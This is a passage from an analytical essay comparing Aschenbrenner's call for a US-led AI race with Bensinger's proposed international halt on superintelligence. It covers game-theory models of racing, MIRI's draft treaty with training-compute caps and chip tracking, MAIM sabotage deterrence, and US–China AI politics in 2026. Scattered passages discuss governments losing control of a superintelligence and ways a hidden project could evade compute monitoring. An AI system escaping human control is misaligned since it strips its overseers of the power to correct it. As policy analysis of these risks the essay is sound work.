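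Katzke and Futerman call the same game a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but their table appears to swap these numbers, which makes cooperating the best choice in every case. They concede that a rational state might still race. American leaders would build a system if they saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if they didn't, and regarded Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. By the same reasoning, leaders who saw a 90 percent chance of losing control would build only if they were more than 90 percent sure that China would.

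In more detailed models, the answer also depends on the size of the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, compares fast development with slower, more careful development. In its model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. A and B are the payoffs for reaching AGI first and second, x is the chance that a careful country still beats a fast one, and c is the loss from catastrophic risk, which both countries bear. Suppose that first place is worth 10 units more than second and that the careful country would still win 20 percent of the time. A country that speeds up alone then gains 3 units, so cooperation is stable if the shared loss is above 3.

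But the careful countries in this model still build AGI, so it describes a more cautious race rather than the halt that Bensinger wants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium. It assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. In the model, when two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the only stable outcome if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. If it is worse than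 that, each country would pause even if its rival raced.

That last result depends on the model's generous assumption that a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and with no risk. Bensinger would say that no pause of a few years could make superintelligence safe. Roussel and colleagues also find that when one country is ahead, it may pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

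### A rival who sees less danger

These models mostly assume that both governments see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same beliefs about risks and benefits, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Yet much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Bensinger is about how large p is, and governments could disagree just as widely.

Suppose one country puts p at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.05. The rival builds, because by its own figures building is better whatever the other country does. The cautious country then gets 0.03 if it halts and 0.065 if it builds, so it does slightly better by joining a race that it expects to kill everyone. This is the strongest case for the commenter's argument. Trust won't solve the problem, because the rival would prefer to build even if it trusted the other country to halt.

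But the cautious country gains very little by joining the race. It would gain 21 times as much if both sides halted instead of both building, so it has far more reason to persuade or stop the rival than to compete with it. Given these numbers, it makes sense that MIRI put communications and policy ahead of technical research.

Joining the race could also make things worse. If a second competitor led both sides to take less care and raised p from 0.9 to above about 0.95, the chance of survival would fall by more than half, from 10 percent to less than 4.6 percent, and the cautious country would do better to stay out. Aschenbrenner's description of a neck-and-neck race, with no time for safety, suggests that this could happen. Whether anyone could verify or enforce a halt is a separate question.

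### China's intentions

Bensinger thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had a "remarkably small" appetite for AGI. He expected China's leaders to be more worried that a race would leave China behind, or endanger the regime, than excited by the opportunity. He thought Aschenbrenner was imagining a future problem and proposing a very complicated solution.

Aschenbrenner had already answered this. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, without claiming that it already had. He expected visible progress and soaring revenues to get its attention, and thought China could then compete by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing American methods. China's own AI chips cost perhaps two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He thought China could afford that, but wasn't sure how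 many chips it could make.

Chinese companies are certainly taking advanced AI seriously now. One sign is the small gap between Chinese and American models. Another, which Roussel and colleagues mention, is that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The government's aims are less clear. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be concentrating more on spreading AI through its economy than on building the most advanced models. That would be a different kind of competition from the one Aschenbrenner feared, although widespread use also produces money and expertise that a later crash program could use.

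During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are specifically about superintelligence.

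Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, even as they competed for supremacy (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At talks in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

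These agreements make it harder to argue that China will not discuss the dangers, though none of them limits what either country may build. Xi's remarks fit Bensinger's guess that Chinese leaders are more worried than excited, but they could also come from a government that was behind and wanted the country ahead to slow down. From their public statements alone, Trump looks more like the confident rival in the example than Xi does.

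### Whether talk of a race creates one

Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued in a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that *Situational Awareness* helps to bring about the race it predicts. He used the theory of securitization, which explains how people come to see an issue as a threat to survival and so accept extraordinary measures against it. A government has a reason to cooperate with others if it sees AI as a threat to humanity, but a reason to race if it sees a rival's AI as a threat to the nation.

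Futerman relied on a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who examined how great powers had responded to dangers such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that they tended to fail when they put national security ahead of humanity. Futerman saw the same priorities in Aschenbrenner, who mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times by Futerman's count. The count alone is weak evidence, but Aschenbrenner does spend far more effort on China as a threat than on international control of AI. Bensinger also discusses national security, but he treats the technology itself as the threat.

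Aschenbrenner's plan requires the government to treat AI as a race until it has a healthy lead, then slow down when doing so matters most. In the essay, Futerman doubted that officials who had come to see AI supremacy as a matter of survival would slow down once they were ahead. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb program had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

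There is some evidence that the idea of a race spread. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, a US congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Katzke and Futerman note. The timing doesn't show that Aschenbrenner caused this. American and Chinese companies also had their own commercial reasons to compete.

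## The proposed international halt and whether it could hold

Premise 4 is that governments can stop anyone from building superintelligence. Bensinger's post has only two short paragraphs on how they would do it. He filled in some details in the comments, and colleagues at MIRI drafted a full treaty the following year.

### What Bensinger proposed

Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance that would prohibit smarter-than-human AI "until we're in a radically different position". As a first step for governments that weren't yet convinced, he suggested confining frontier development to a limited number of computing clusters and monitoring them all under the same rules, which would forbid catastrophically dangerous uses. Every country that signed would get equal treatment, and no government would be exempt, which rules out the government-led Project that Aschenbrenner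 expected.

The clusters are meant to keep the chips in a few known places, so that governments can shut development down once enough of them see the danger. If the chips were scattered around the world, governments that decided to stop might be unable to. Under Bensinger's first step, anyone might still be able to rent chips in a cluster and retrain a free model there. He explicitly rejects using the clusters for a joint international effort to build AGI, like the Multinational AGI Consortium that one commenter on LessWrong mentioned.

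To show that the danger was widely accepted, Bensinger cited a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He wrote that the three most-cited AI scientists (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever) and the three leading labs had said there that AI's trajectory posed a serious risk of human extinction. This is a little stronger than what they signed. The signatories, who included the labs' chief executives, agreed in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability and proposed no policy.

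They did not agree later about a ban either. Hinton and Bengio endorsed one in October 2025 by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Sutskever had by then co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, to build the technology.

### Breakout

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful", mainly because of breakout, in which a country secretly or suddenly abandons an agreement to gain a decisive advantage. He explains the problem in a footnote about nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to large cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads. If one had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating offered little advantage. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because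 a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be similarly unstable, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a cheater could win before anyone reacted.

As the payoff example showed, a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have little reason to break out of a halt, but Bensinger can't assume that every government would expect this. Aschenbrenner was describing a treaty signed in the middle of a tight race, with superintelligence months away. The better reply is that if countries stopped much earlier, a cheater would have further to go, and the others would have longer to notice and respond.

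MIRI's proposed treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) would let countries keep their AI chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a country with those chips might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If countries instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let countries keep the chips as a compromise between safety and political feasibility, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to compensate for the added risk. Bensinger gave them feedback, though that doesn't mean he endorses every choice.

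### What governments would ban

A commenter on LessWrong asked how anyone would define smarter-than-human AI, since the chess program Stockfish plays better than any person and nobody is worried about it. Bensinger answered that governments could start by prohibiting very large training runs. He admitted that size is an imperfect measure of danger, but inspectors can estimate a run's size before it starts, while they can test a system's intelligence only after someone has built it. He wanted a conservative cap, and he expected governments to lower it as better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

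Scher and colleagues propose limits on training runs based on the total number of arithmetic operations each uses. Countries would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft also gives a limit of 10²³ for post-training, the further training of an existing model. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the 10²⁴ cap.

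Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. This is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips and a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC uses. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move it to a monitored facility.

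An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. Running at half capacity, sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule easily, but would have to run the cluster for years or link it with many others to break the main prohibition. The draft would restrict research on that kind of distributed training.

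Countries would also have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. They would not rely on voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

### Research driven underground

Another commenter thought a ban would fail as the war on drugs had. If governments closed the large clusters, the commenter argued, people would look harder for algorithms that could run on modest hardware, just as prohibition had made some drugs more potent. Perhaps half of all AI practitioners would oppose the ban and look for ways around it, while the governments enforcing it would have stopped building stronger AI.

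Bensinger agreed that a ban would create this pressure. He had never assumed that superintelligence requires huge clusters. He did not think a pause could be permanent, but he imagined that it could last "quite a few decades" with luck and well-designed laws. He wanted people to use that time to work on human enhancement (making people more intelligent) and plausibly on alignment research. He still described MIRI's best idea for saving the world as a massive longshot and wanted people to keep looking for others.

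Scher and colleagues would go further and ban some research. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about two years a training run at the 10²⁴ cap would match a run of 10²⁵ operations today, and eventually people could train dangerous systems on home computers. A single discovery can also speed up progress suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The draft would therefore have countries restrict work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and on better AI chips, but allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

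They think countries could enforce this because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, far fewer than drug police have to deal with. But the estimate counts only people, and a hidden project with copies of a model that could automate AI research would need fewer human experts. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that such models may be close.

Scher and colleagues had wanted the halt to begin well before anyone built a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, and their draft mostly covers training. In November 2025 they believed their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but warned that further advances could make it less effective. A treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive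 controls they had hoped to avoid.

### Who would run it and who would stop first

One of Bensinger's more sympathetic commenters complained that advocates of international coordination rarely explained how it would work. The commenter said policymakers would want to know who would run the institutions, who would pay for them, and what would happen when the United States and China disagreed, and suggested looking at the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which never took effect.

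In MIRI's draft, the United States and China initially make up an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent. A technical body under the Council tracks chips, monitors training and updates the limits, and its director can change a limit for up to 30 days in an emergency. Unanimity protects each country from the other, but because the Council has to approve inspections, either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own facilities. Both would therefore continue to use their own intelligence services to verify compliance.

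A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, and the others would use that time to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for lifting the ban, which make Bensinger's phrase "radically different position" somewhat more specific. Alignment researchers might first need many years of success and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Countries would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop the AI. Bensinger did not want a joint project at the start of the halt, but under these conditions one could begin when the halt ends.

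The scheme has drawbacks even if it works. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks. They argue that the current course is more dangerous to liberty because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

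Some readers thought the United States should stop first. One argued on LessWrong that if Americans asked China to stop while they kept building, Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that the Americans didn't believe their own warnings. If the United States instead set up a national commission with the power to ban dangerous training runs, China might do the same, and the two commissions could then cooperate. But stopping first would gain little time if negotiations failed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

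### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also hold each other back without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if necessary, bomb the data centers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement, but he and his coauthors don't propose a ban. They argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change the fact that governments see AI as a means to military dominance.

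MAIM doesn't require governments to agree about p(doom). A government has reason to sabotage a rival's AI project whether it thinks the rival will lose control of the AI or keep control and use it. Even a government that is confident about alignment would have to expect an attack on its own project. MAIM therefore addresses the hardest case for Bensinger, a government that sees little danger and wants to build regardless of what others do.

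Deterrence works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and know the threshold for escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues count setting such thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the open-ended problems that technical fixes alone won't solve. They recommend clear warnings about how each side would escalate, openness about data centers, and building those centers far from cities. But they also want countries to keep competing in AI, so capabilities would continue to rise toward the threshold. A government that misjudged how close it was could start a war or lose control of its AI.

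MIRI's draft treaty also ultimately depends on force. If signatories had credible evidence of a superintelligence project, they could respond with trade restrictions. In an emergency, or after everything else had failed, they could launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop when the project stopped. This might work against a small country, but using force against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. The treaty would therefore restrain those two mainly by making cheating easier to see and its consequences easier to predict.

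### What each plan asks of governments

Matt Reardon, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested how Aschenbrenner might answer Bensinger. He wrote that many terrible plans begin with "get everyone to agree with me", and that persuading all the necessary governments that p(doom) was high was wildly improbable. He thought making institutions somewhat more sensitive to risk was also improbable, but less so. Reardon added that a campaign for a halt would use up effort that could have made the race safer, and that even a small lapse in governments' will to enforce a halt could quickly lead to catastrophe, because chips and algorithms would keep improving.

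Bensinger replied that his plan required much less of governments. They ban things all the time, often by copying each other's laws, and a ban on superintelligence would be a yes-or-no decision. They wouldn't have to judge the danger precisely and might even need to overreact. Aschenbrenner's plan, he argued, required a large bureaucracy to act with extreme precision, although many of its staff would have mistaken beliefs about AGI and alignment. Officials would also need far more understanding to align a superintelligence than to fear one. Even if the government did everything right, the plan could still fail, because the United States could not monopolize superintelligence or keep a long enough lead if it took less computing power than Aschenbrenner expected.

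The argument is more persuasive about imposing a ban than about maintaining one. Under MIRI's 15-article draft, inspectors would have to find chips, monitor laboratories and revise limits for decades, through many changes of government. Bensinger's plan therefore requires ordinary competence for much longer than the few years of near-perfect judgment that Aschenbrenner's requires.

Mistakes under Bensinger's halt could also be easier to correct than mistakes under Aschenbrenner's plan. If inspectors missed a hidden cluster this year, they might still find it next year, before anyone had used it to build a superintelligence. A government that wrongly trusted a superintelligence might have no chance to correct the error. But Aschenbrenner's plan can start with one willing government, while Bensinger's needs at least two to succeed. Reardon thought the choice depended on p(doom). At 5 percent,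 the halt looked like the bigger gamble, and at 90 percent, the race did.

### The politics of a halt in 2026

Bensinger wrote in 2024 that there was already a lot of energy behind saying no to superintelligence. By late 2026 there was more. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

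The sponsors chose the kind of definition that Bensinger had avoided. Their ban covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion seems closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and some current models might meet it. Reason raised the problem of current models in the title of "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). It also reported that Casar now considered a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

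Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

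Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had moved closer to Bensinger's position. Both had called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). On September 23 they asked the Security Council for international safeguards, and Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei wanted countries to agree on common standards for testing models and ways to verify their capabilities. Such verification would be useful for a halt, but neither man was asking for one. At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected both a pause and new global governance, as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Britain said it would seek a single set of global safety standards when it took over the G20 the next year.

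Companies also face legal risks if they try to slow down together. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown"). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Companies would have a much better defense if a law required them to slow down, which is a practical argument for leaving the decision to governments.

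MIRI expects that governments would adopt its treaty in stages. In its proposed sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits on training only after that. MIRI thinks an alarming accident or a surge of public support could speed this up.

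Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is a small step of this kind, though it came without the promises and chip tracking that MIRI would put first. Their summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each country would tell the other.
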